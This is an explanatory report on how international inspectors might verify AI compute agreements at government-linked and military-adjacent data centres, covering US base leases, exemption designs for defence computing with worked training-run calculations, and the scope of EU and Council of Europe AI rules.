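# Inspecting government-linked and military-adjacent AI computing facilities

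## The facilities and what a right to inspect them consists of

An AI computing facility is a data centre full of specialised chips that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of these sites belong to private firms and serve ordinary customers, but a growing number have some tie to a state. A government may own the land, pay for the building, hold shares in the operator, or use part of the computing for its armed forces. Proposals for international limits on AI usually assume that inspectors could visit these sites to check compliance. As of the end of 2026, no international agreement gives anyone the right to make such visits, and most experience with comparable inspections comes from nuclear plants, chemical factories and banks.

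A government-linked facility is one that a state owns, funds, hosts or controls through a company, regardless of the work done there. A military-adjacent facility is on military land or shares buildings, staff or chips with defence or intelligence work, and many sites fit both definitions.

### What shows from outside

AI compute means the chips together with the networking, power and cooling they need. One rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, a standard product of 2025, draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts of power for computing can run about 830 racks, or some 60,000 chips. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. A large site therefore needs its own substation or power plant and long rows of cooling equipment, all of which commercial satellites can photograph. Anyone who learns the size of the power supply can estimate the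 maximum number of chips at the site.

Permits and utility filings often make the estimate more precise. Companies are building two very large campuses around El Paso, Texas, and the Army plans a third at Fort Bliss. ProPublica's *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans* reports that Oracle's campus will have fuel cells able to produce 2.45 gigawatts, under an air permit for up to 8.8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The reporters used the local utility's regulatory filings to calculate emissions of up to 1.3 million tons for Meta's campus. They could not give a figure for Fort Bliss because the Army had released so little information.

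Data centers on military land can leave fewer records with local utilities and regulators. Developers on the first two Army sites are to build their own power and water supply, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build commercial data centers*, so a local utility may have no record of the load. Some of the bases the Army has since offered are also under exclusive federal jurisdiction. According to The National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases*, this may limit the authority of state and local regulators, who would have no permit files to publish if they could not require permits.

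The computing in these facilities leaves almost no outward sign. A practised observer might be able to use power readings to tell a long training run from the daily rise and fall of customer traffic. The readings would not show whether a model is civilian or military, because both kinds can run on the same chips and send encrypted data over the same kind of fibre. Someone has to enter the facility or see the operator's records to find that out.

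### Four kinds of facility

Commercial data centres on military land are the newest kind of facility, and the American armed services are trying to create them by leasing out sites. Section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code lets a military department lease land that it wants to keep but is not fully using. These leases normally last no more than five years and can be revoked by the department, but its secretary may waive both limits in the interest of national defence or the public. The base is the landlord and does not have to become a customer of the data centre.

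In March 2026 the Army chose two companies for exclusive negotiations on data centres. Carlyle, an investment firm, would build on about 1,384 acres (5.6 square kilometres) at Fort Bliss. CyrusOne, a data centre company held by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, would build on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies bear the whole cost, from financing to decommissioning, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The Army's solicitation had indicated 50-year leases. The Army prefers payment in kind to cash, and CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission* lists computing power as a possible form of payment, with developers free to sell the remaining capacity.

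The complex planned for the Army base at Fort Bliss would be a mixed-use site, with commercial and defence computing side by side. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its own business and the military would have a more secure portion. Army officials spoke of about 100 megawatts of computing at first and 3 gigawatts of electricity by 2029, slightly more than El Paso Electric can now generate in total. Based on the rack figures above, a complex of that size could hold well over a million chips.

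Both projects are still at an early stage. The Army had no definitive agreement with Carlyle in April, and in October ProPublica still described the Fort Bliss campus as planned. *The Army greenlit a large data center in Tooele County* (Banta, 2026) reported on 6 December that Dugway had no final deal either. The Army aims to begin operations in fiscal year 2027 at Fort Bliss and 2029 at Dugway.

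The Air Force began earlier and on different terms, offering 3,101 acres on five bases in October 2025, two-thirds of it at Edwards in California, according to Breaking Defense. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land* reports that leases could run for up to 50 years, with the tenant paying for all utilities. The sites are primarily for commercial use. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says the Air Force is neither required nor guaranteed to use them, and that the department will move the base fence where feasible so that data centre staff need not pass through base security. A tenant with its own gate and no defence customers would have little connection to the military beyond its landlord. Inspectors there would face roughly the conditions of an ordinary commercial site, while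 at Fort Bliss they would have a military computing hall next door.

Demand for the Air Force land has been uneven. Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal* reports that the companies involved at Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee told the service they would not bid by the 29 May deadline. The National Law Review reports "mixed results" for the 2025 offers generally and attributes them to developers' wariness of federal leasing restrictions, environmental review and base security. The service tried again in April 2026, offering about 4,700 acres at three installations in Alaska, this time for cash at fair market value or more, according to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF takes steps for potential Alaskan AI data centers*.

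The Army's latest call for proposals, from November 2026, favours data centres suited to secret work. It covers nine more bases, with initial leases of 25 years and a deadline of 18 January 2027. Developers must propose a power plant and may add a data centre. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026) explains that the Army ranks physically isolated data-centre campuses fit for Top Secret work first and ordinary large-scale AI facilities second. The Army does not commit to buying anything from either. Bidders must be majority American-owned. They cannot negotiate the main terms of the lease, so a tenant willing to admit outside inspectors would probably need the Army to write that permission in.

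A second kind of facility is the commercial cloud region for classified work, a group of data centres that a cloud company runs as one unit. Amazon Web Services has run one for Top Secret work since 2014, originally for the Central Intelligence Agency. In November 2025 it announced up to $50 billion of further AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, part of it in its Secret and Top Secret regions. The company owns the equipment, but the network has no connection to the public internet and the staff hold security clearances. Fort Bliss would have a commercial part where a visit could begin, but a region of this kind has none.

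State-backed campuses abroad raise a different difficulty because several parties have a say in inspections. In Abu Dhabi, the technology group G42, chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, is developing a campus planned for 5 gigawatts. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt. The host state controls access to the site, American companies run the machines, and the US government set conditions when it licensed the export of the chips. Even if all the customers are civilian, the host has military reasons to guard the layout. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) cites a report in *The Guardian* that Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain.

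The last kind is the classified site that a government owns outright. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, belongs to the US nuclear weapons agency and simulates the behaviour of warheads. It contains more than 40,000 AMD accelerators of a type also used for AI. The government keeps the machine's calculations secret but publishes its speed and chip model, so outsiders already have hardware information that would be hard to get for many commercial sites. More government-owned capacity may follow. In May 2026 the Pentagon asked for a further $30 billion to build very large data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Trump's Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026).

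Some sites fall between these kinds. A federally owned campus in Ohio, which OpenAI may lease under a guarantee of roughly $250 billion from Nvidia, is government-linked but not on a base. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) describes the Commerce Secretary helping to decide which company gets the power there. In Utah, a state agency for military development controls the land where the private Stratos project is being built. The project's taxes would pay for National Guard buildings, and its backers hope for defence customers, according to FOX 13's *Here are the ties between the Stratos data center and the U.S*. One defence contract could make Stratos a mixed-use site without any change visible by satellite. A list of covered facilities would need regular revision for that reason alone.

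### The parts of an inspection right

An inspection right is a legal entitlement to enter a site or obtain its records in order to check compliance with a stated rule. The parties need to agree on the rule first because it determines what inspectors need. Inspectors can check a cap on the number of chips by counting them, but a count gives them little evidence about a ban on training models above a certain size, for which they need to know how the chips ran over weeks or months. The parties then have to settle who may enter, where, and with how much notice, what the visitors may see and record, who reads the report, and what happens as a result.

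Inspectors might be officials of a rival government, staff of an international agency or employees of an auditing firm. Whoever sends them is the inspecting party, and the side whose facility they enter is the inspected party. Agreements commonly give the inspected party some say over who the inspectors are. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, proposes its inspectors by name, and the state may reject them.

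The place that inspectors may enter is hard to define. At Fort Bliss, a right to enter "the data centre" might cover only Carlyle's halls, or also the military portion, or also the power plant that would feed both. The inspected party normally starts with a declaration, a formal statement of its sites, chips or activities, and inspectors compare what they find with it. Any part that they may not enter is a closed area. Closed areas are a particular problem for chip counts, because if the operator can move racks from an open hall into a closed one, inspectors can't determine the total from an accurate count of the open hall.

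Notice periods in existing treaties range from days to hours. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing an inspection on suspicion of a violation gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that most of the agency's members have accepted, sets 24 hours for many visits, or two hours for a building on a site where inspectors are already at work. A full computing rack weighs more than a tonne and connects to liquid cooling pipes, so an operator could not clear out a large hall overnight. But an operator can stop a training run in seconds and delete files almost as fast. Short notice would therefore help with inspecting hardware but much less with finding evidence of its use, unless the agreement also requires the operator to keep logs.

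The terms of inspection also cover whether inspectors may take photographs, read serial numbers, meter the power, copy logs or question staff. Each of these can reveal more than the rule requires. For example, a plan of the power feeds and cooling plant helps confirm how many chips a site can run, but it would also help someone target a drone attack. Negotiators in other fields have responded to this transparency-security trade-off with managed access, meaning entry under agreed restrictions that protect unrelated secrets.

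A state may accept a detailed inspection report if it stays with an international secretariat but refuse the same report if it goes to a rival's defence ministry. The IAEA keeps most of its inspection data confidential and gives its conclusions to member states. Its governing board can report a state's non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council. An agreement on AI compute would have to specify some equivalent response to non-compliance, even if only a deadline for explaining a discrepancy and a forum to hear the dispute.

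A negotiator can ask for more than one form of checking. In an audit, an assessor compares records and systems with a standard, usually by appointment and sometimes without entering the machine halls. The audit is independent only if the assessor answers to neither the operator nor the agency that uses the site. A routine inspection is a physical visit, made on a schedule or within an annual quota. It is the easiest kind of entry to accept because it tests the declaration without implying an accusation.

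A challenge inspection takes place at short notice because one party believes another has broken the rule, and it may concern an undeclared site. The requesting party risks embarrassment if the team finds nothing, and it may reveal how it got its information. Continuous monitoring relies on instruments left in place between visits, such as cameras, seals or power meters. At a site like Fort Bliss, a meter on each power feed could show at any hour how the load divides between the commercial and military halls, which a team could otherwise see only during a visit. But the meter would sit in the inspected party's building, so the inspecting party would worry about tampering, and the inspected party would worry about what else the device transmits.

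### What the United States and China have said

Washington and Beijing have so far exchanged assurances about military AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. This agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks, according to Voice of America (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). In China's broader and vaguer account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (quoted in Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

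Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. Visits to data centres alone would not be enough to monitor it, because the chips run in much the same way whether or not an officer approves a strike. That approval depends on command-post procedures and the officer's software. The two governments have also yet to decide which operations count as major military actions and how much human participation is enough, so inspectors would not yet have a rule to check.

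## Deciding whether defence-linked facilities should be covered

If the United States and China agreed on a rule that inspectors could check, they would still have to decide whether it applied to defence sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a plausible rule under which each country must declare in advance any training run (the computing that creates a model) above an agreed size. The two governments could leave defence sites out, cover them like any other site, exempt a fixed amount of computing, or start with a generous exemption and shrink it on a schedule.

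### What inspectors could conclude

If the agreement leaves defence sites out, inspectors who find nothing wrong can report only that civilian computing complied, not that the whole country did. The exclusion would also weaken the search for secret facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites. An analyst would spot a building with unusual power and cooling, and a team would go to inspect it. If defence sites were excluded, a government could block that inspection by saying the building was military, whether or not that was true. The operator of a mixed-use site could also exempt a commercial hall from inspection by signing a defence customer.

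An agreement that excludes defence-linked facilities would still be useful. Private companies do most advanced AI development, so an agreement covering only them would slow or reveal much of it. Governments could also conclude such an agreement sooner, since their armed forces would have little reason to object.

Full coverage supports the strongest conclusion, that no declared site of any kind broke the rule, but it would still leave out undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that inspectors would struggle to find data centres that are underwater or that their owners have hidden with good security.

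A capped exemption gives inspectors an upper limit on possible cheating. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that a state can fairly easily show what a declared site is doing, but can hardly prove that no other site exists. Counting chips helps because the stock is finite, so the more chips inspectors account for, the fewer remain for forbidden work. Inspectors who know that 70,000 chips are exempt can't tell what those chips did last month, but they can calculate the largest training run the chips could have completed. The calculation fails if the country is also making chips in secret.

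An exemption that shrinks in steps sets the same kind of limit, and each step tightens it. In the early years, the inspecting party has weak assurance and a promise of stronger assurance later, so it needs a way to respond if the other side stops after the first reduction.

### The case against coverage

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that a transparency-security trade-off keeps rivals paying for weapons when both could save money by agreeing to hold fewer. Each side needs enough access to detect cheating, but the same access may show it where its rival is weak.

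Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal is possible only if some level of transparency is high enough to expose cheating in time to respond, yet low enough that a state doesn't lose more in security than it gains from the agreement. They find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. According to Daley's summary of their account, the problem is worst when satellites and spies cannot detect cheating on their own and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden activities go on together. Mixed-use AI sites closely fit that description.

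How much a state loses depends on what the inspectors learn. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing United Nations inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. At the other extreme they describe, a rival's intelligence agencies already know everything an inspection could reveal, so the state loses nothing by allowing it. AI sites hold information of both kinds. A rival can already estimate the size of a large campus from satellite images, so a government gives away little by declaring it. It gives away far more by showing which agencies use the chips and for what. A government could therefore reasonably let inspectors count the chips in a military hall but refuse to let them see what the chips are used for.

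Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the theory in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. They consider how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the wider economy and armed forces. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to any of them. Daley cautions that the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspection system partly because of the technology, but also because governments quarrelled over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

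AI compute, in Daley's view, sits uneasily between silos and fermenters, because a large cluster is easy to see but its use is not.

If the rule limits the size of any training run, inspectors do not need to know whether a run is military. If it exempts "military work", they must either establish that the work in the exempt hall is military or take the operator's word for it. Exempting a fixed number of chips, which the government may use for any purpose, avoids this. A cap on the number of exempt chips is therefore easier to police than an exemption for a category of work, and it protects secrets at least as well.

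### Whether better monitoring would help

Daley accepts that better instruments can ease the trade-off by letting inspectors confirm more while seeing less, but argues that they can also worsen it. Even if a site reported only periodic totals of chip use, an analyst with good AI tools could compare those totals with power data, satellite images, job advertisements and chip shipments, and work out when a laboratory runs its experiments or how often a country's computing breaks down. The inspected party also has to consider what future systems might extract from the data it hands over now.

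A government that fears espionage hands over less information, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement then cite that doubt and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive access, which increases the fear of espionage. So better monitoring can leave the two governments with fewer terms that both would accept.

No AI agreement exists on which to test this, and Daley's evidence is historical analogy. He proposes a design standard called filterability rather than concluding that governments should give up on monitoring. Engineers would build each monitoring channel to report compliance separately from all other information, and the inspected party could check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Daley calls it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. If it doesn't, defence sites are most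 at risk because they hold more information that a rival would want.

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026 showed that a state at war may attack commercial computing sites, and that it can find them without an inspection treaty. Keeping a large campus's address secret therefore offers little protection. Inspectors could still reveal the layout of power and cooling, which building holds the most valuable chips, and which of several similar sites does the military work. Daley also mentions how quickly a country could mobilise its computing and where the bottlenecks are.

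Harack and colleagues expect armed forces that depend on AI chips to resist telling a rival where all of them are, since the rival could use the locations for cyberattacks as well as physical attacks. They suggest research on data centres in shipping containers, which the owner could move to undisclosed places after inspectors had verified them. That might suit a small military installation, but not the planned campus at Fort Bliss, which could not move. For sites of that size, it is more practical to limit what inspectors record inside, or to keep AI compute away from secret work, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends.

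### What the published proposals do with military computing

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, states the civilian-only approach most clearly. It proposes that an international organisation certify whole countries for their regulation of civilian AI, and it leaves military systems aside. The report by Harack and colleagues, which Trager co-wrote, notes that most proposals have concerned civilian AI and that there is still little discussion of how to govern military AI.

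In the later report, Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes, and that future treaties might need to put even those uses under detailed rules. They present this assumption as deliberately pessimistic, so that any method that works under it would also work at easier sites. The assumption is not a recommendation to cover every base. They find that nobody can reliably verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even after that effort.

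The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of AI more capable than humans, has gone further and drafted treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. The H100 is an Nvidia chip released in 2022 and often used by researchers as a unit of computing. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

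This threshold has no military exception. The draft allows different methods at sites that matter to national security, with more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security during their visits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring, but argue that someone must still verify that no dangerous AI work is happening at these sites. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

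That last provision makes the draft much stricter than its language on sensitive sites suggests. A defence ministry could negotiate how its facilities are checked, but it could not refuse checks and continue computing. Scher and colleagues also concede that lighter terms at some facilities could look unfair and put the agreement at risk. That complaint would have some merit if one country kept most of its chips on military bases and the other in commercial data centres.

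The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China jointly slow AI development. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that both countries would send all chips, old and new, to data centres that the other may audit. On its face, this includes military chips. The planners estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and they assume the worst about the remaining 1.5%, that a rival has hidden them and is using them to train a dangerous military AI. They calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

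The 1.5% is an allowance for cheating, and a negotiated military exemption would be added to it. If each country also exempted a tenth of its computing, the unaudited share could be more than seven times that allowance, and the estimate of a decade would no longer hold.

Plan A contains one capped exemption, to protect consumer privacy. According to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, AI companies could use at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to answer users without keeping any record of the exchange, and could run only relatively weak models on them. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of compute were private. A military exemption could likewise limit both the number of chips and the models they run, but someone would have to check which models the exempt chips were running.

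Under Plan A, each country could destroy much of the other's computing if the deal collapsed, though it would lose its own as well. The critic also doubts that leaders would give a rival this power over their economies, since the side less dependent on AI chips might use it for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The objection is stronger for defence sites, because if command systems and intelligence analysis ran in the same data centres, leaders would also be risking their defences.

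Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, treat military AI as the main problem. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, but write in their own name. They want agreements that limit dangerous military applications, and they call for monitoring of the compute used to develop them. But they say that verification is not ready. Nuclear inspectors could use physical measurements, such as the neutron readings that distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one, but experts have no comparable test to reveal an AI system's harmful behaviour beforehand. They suggest that it may be too early for formal AI arms control, and that governments could begin with voluntary transparency about their military AI.

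Proposals differ on coverage largely because they address different harms. A government that mainly wants safe commercial products loses little by leaving out the armed forces. If the aim is to stop anyone from building a dangerously capable system, it matters little whether a company or an army builds it, so an unlimited military exclusion would defeat the purpose. Neither Scher and colleagues nor the AI Futures Project includes one. The remaining option is a limited exemption, whose value depends on its size.

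### How much computing an exemption could hide

Consider a campus with 1 gigawatt of power that exempts 100 megawatts for defence work. An H100-class chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server and the cooling is included, so the exempt part can run about 71,000 chips. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40% of the maximum is a reasonable figure for a large training run. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the daily total is

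71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

The exempt part, a tenth of one campus, would reach 10²⁵ operations in 4 days and 10²⁶ in 40. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶.

Newer chips shorten these times. The Blackwell racks described earlier draw 1.67 kilowatts per chip, and cooling adds another tenth, for a total of 1.83 kilowatts. The earlier estimate of 60,000 chips per 100 megawatts left out cooling. Each chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the same 16-bit precision. With utilisation still at 40%, the two generations compare as follows.

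| Chip | Power per chip, with cooling | Chips in 100 MW | Operations a day | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 class | 1.4 kW | 71,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4 days | 40 days |
| Blackwell | 1.83 kW | 54,500 | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 2 days | 21 days |

These are upper limits, and a hall that spent most of its time on ordinary defence work would fall far short of them. The limits could also be higher. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the speed of an H100. On those assumptions, even the older chips would reach 10²⁶ in about 16 days.

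The exemption covers about 4,500 times as many H100s as the largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored. Those chips could reach the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in six minutes and its ban threshold of 10²⁴ in under ten hours. They could train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, in less than two days. An exemption of this size is compatible with an agreement about the very largest training runs, but not with one on MIRI's terms.

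A negotiator can also calculate the size of the exemption from the threshold. Suppose exempt chips must not be able to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations within a year. At 40% utilisation, that allows about 7,900 H100s, which need 11 megawatts, or about 3,200 Blackwell chips, which need 6 megawatts. The armed forces would find this very restrictive. El Capitan, the American nuclear weapons computer, already has more than 40,000 accelerators in roughly the same class as the H100, and could in principle pass 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks. A country with such a machine would have to declare it separately and accept some check on its use, or argue for a higher threshold.

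How the parties express the limit also matters. Even a small percentage of a large facility can be a lot of computing power. For example, 10% of the 3 gigawatts planned for Fort Bliss is 300 megawatts, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in two weeks with H100s. Scher and colleagues say of unmonitored chips generally that the risk comes from their absolute number as well as their share of the total. A limit in megawatts is better, but it loosens whenever the owner installs more efficient chips. Switching from H100s to Blackwells alone nearly doubles the computing that 100 megawatts can support. A limit in operations per second avoids this problem if the inspected party declares which chips it has installed.

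The cap also has to apply to the country's total exempt capacity. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to split a training run across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, ten campuses with 100 exempt megawatts each could work as a single 1-gigawatt site and complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four days.

Limits on training don't cover everything an exempt hall could do. The government could copy a model that a company had trained openly, under inspection, and adapt it in secret. Scher and colleagues would ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ operations, but the 71,000 chips in the example could perform that many in an hour. The same chips could also run the finished model for any purpose. If the agreement restricts how governments use AI as well as how developers train it, inspectors could not tell whether the government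 was complying inside the exempt hall.

### Exemptions that shrink

Starting with a large exemption and reducing it over time might be easiest for a government whose armed forces oppose inspection. Both sides could test the monitoring methods at commercial sites before using them on military bases. But the same amount of exempt computing would achieve more each year. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three annually.

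At that rate, an exemption of 100 megawatts would have to fall to 33 after one year, 11 after two and under 4 after three to keep the exempt chips from training more capable models than they could at the start. Even if the parties halved the exemption every year, the exempt chips' capability would still grow by half each year. MIRI's draft deals with this by also banning research into more efficient training methods.

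Efficient methods of building AI also make secret government projects more dangerous. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter argued that the American and Chinese governments could probably build larger covert projects than anyone else. If both learned of a very efficient way to build superhuman AI, each could use it without the other's knowledge. A lawful exemption for defence-linked facilities would make this easier, because a government would not need to hide the building.

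Scher and colleagues describe phasing sites in by cluster size instead. Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under the agreement in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. The largest military sites would therefore enter at the start, along with the largest commercial ones. This suits inspectors, who can find large sites most easily, but it gives owners of smaller clusters time to hide them. It also does little to persuade an army that objects mainly to inspection of its largest site.

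The exemption for underground nuclear tests shrank over several decades. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the two governments could not agree on how much doubt to accept. The treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests. In 1974 they agreed to cap those tests at 150 kilotons, though the cap did not formally enter into force until 1990. A treaty banning all tests followed in 1996 and is still not in force.

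The 1963 exemption made a useful treaty possible, but the two governments went on testing underground for decades. The delay in banning those tests was partly technical. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out the methods that the 1996 treaty relies on. AI negotiators could not wait that long, given how quickly the same computing becomes more powerful. The 1963 treaty also set no dates for ending the exemption, so every later step needed a new negotiation. A government that accepts an initial exemption for the other side's defence computing would do better if the first agreement set the size and date of each reduction and let it suspend its own reductions if the other side misses one.

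## Legal limits on foreign and international inspectors

Even if two governments agreed on how much defence computing to exempt, inspectors would still need a legal basis for entering the rest. Several recent laws and international texts deal with AI or data centres, but all of them exclude military or security work. Which halls they still cover at a mixed-use site depends on their exact wording.

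### What existing AI and data-centre rules cover

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU. Article 2(3) excludes systems that anyone sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The current wording, which *Article 2 Scope* reproduces with the amendments of July 2026, applies to systems and does not mention buildings, so the Act covers a commercial chatbot even if it runs in the rack next to an excluded targeting system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, the exclusion covers both public and private bodies, so a contractor's defence system is also excluded. If a developer sells the same system to an army and a hospital, the Act still governs the hospital's use because the system is not exclusively military.

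Article 2(3) also leaves each member state's powers over national security untouched. Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that this may protect less than governments expect. Under the EU Court of Justice's case law, a national measure that imposes duties on private companies can remain subject to EU law even if its purpose is national security. A government that puts a commercial operator's hall off limits on security grounds might therefore have to defend that decision in court.

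The Act leaves a larger gap on the civilian side because it does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market. Most of what happens in a training hall is therefore outside the Act, whoever the customer is. Developers must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, but this does not trigger a site inspection.

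The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to let the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for the Act, enter an operator's business premises, land or property in the EU. Its officials may examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms during the visit. A company that refuses an inspection the Office has ordered can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

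This power applies to AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, so it is much narrower than a right to inspect AI compute. "Operator" means the company responsible for the AI system, which may only rent space in someone else's data centre. The landlord could then dispute whether the rented hall counts as the tenant's premises. If an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system, the national regulator must assist. Inspectors would have no power over a purely military system in the same building.

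The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in Vilnius in 2024. Under Article 3, states need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of" their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law (Council of Europe, 2024). A state could still choose to apply it to its intelligence services. The convention does not cover national defence at all, which the European Commission (2025) traces to the organisation's founding Statute.

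The security exemption in the Council of Europe's AI convention is broader than the AI Act's, which covers only "exclusively" military or security systems. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) adds that the official commentary extends the exemption to any type of entity. At a mixed-use site, a government could claim the exemption for a model that both an intelligence agency and ordinary customers will use. The convention still covers purely commercial work, though each state chooses how to apply it to private companies. States report on their own measures within two years of joining and periodically after that, and the convention does not provide for inspectors.

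The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) limits the panel to the non-military domain and requires its 40 experts to synthesise existing research in an annual, non-prescriptive report. The panel could discuss the commercial part of a mixed-use site, but it has no power to collect information from any part of the site.

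EU energy reporting comes closer to what an inspector would want to know. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report that capacity, their floor area and their total energy consumption each year. Based on the power figures used earlier, 500 kilowatts can run nearly 400 H100-class chips, so every large AI site is well above the threshold.

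The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023) exempts data centres that are "used for" defence and civil protection, or that serve those purposes "exclusively". The wording is ambiguous, and a lawyer could argue that "exclusively" applies only to the second case, so that any defence use is enough to exempt a site. The industry association EUDCA reads it more narrowly and tells its members that defence or civil protection must be the site's only function. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) describes the exemption in a new EU rating scheme in the same narrow way, although the draft scheme repeated the ambiguous wording, according to a summary by the law firm Philip Lee.

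On the narrower reading, a mixed-use data centre has to report a total that includes its defence racks. A defence ministry can keep its racks out of that total by putting them in a separate data centre, because each data centre on a campus reports separately. In either case, foreign inspectors would not see the figures, because the Commission and the host state keep each site's data confidential and publish only national and EU totals. The public labels due from August 2027 will rate how efficiently a site uses energy and water, but InfoCom reports that they will not give its total electricity consumption.

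### How the United States admitted nuclear inspectors

The United States has let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites for decades while keeping inspectors away from defence work. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it did not have to accept inspections. It volunteered because countries such as Germany and Japan did not want their nuclear industries to bear the burden of inspections while American competitors were exempt. A 1980 agreement opened civilian facilities to inspection, and an Additional Protocol signed in 1998 expanded what the government declares and where inspectors may go.

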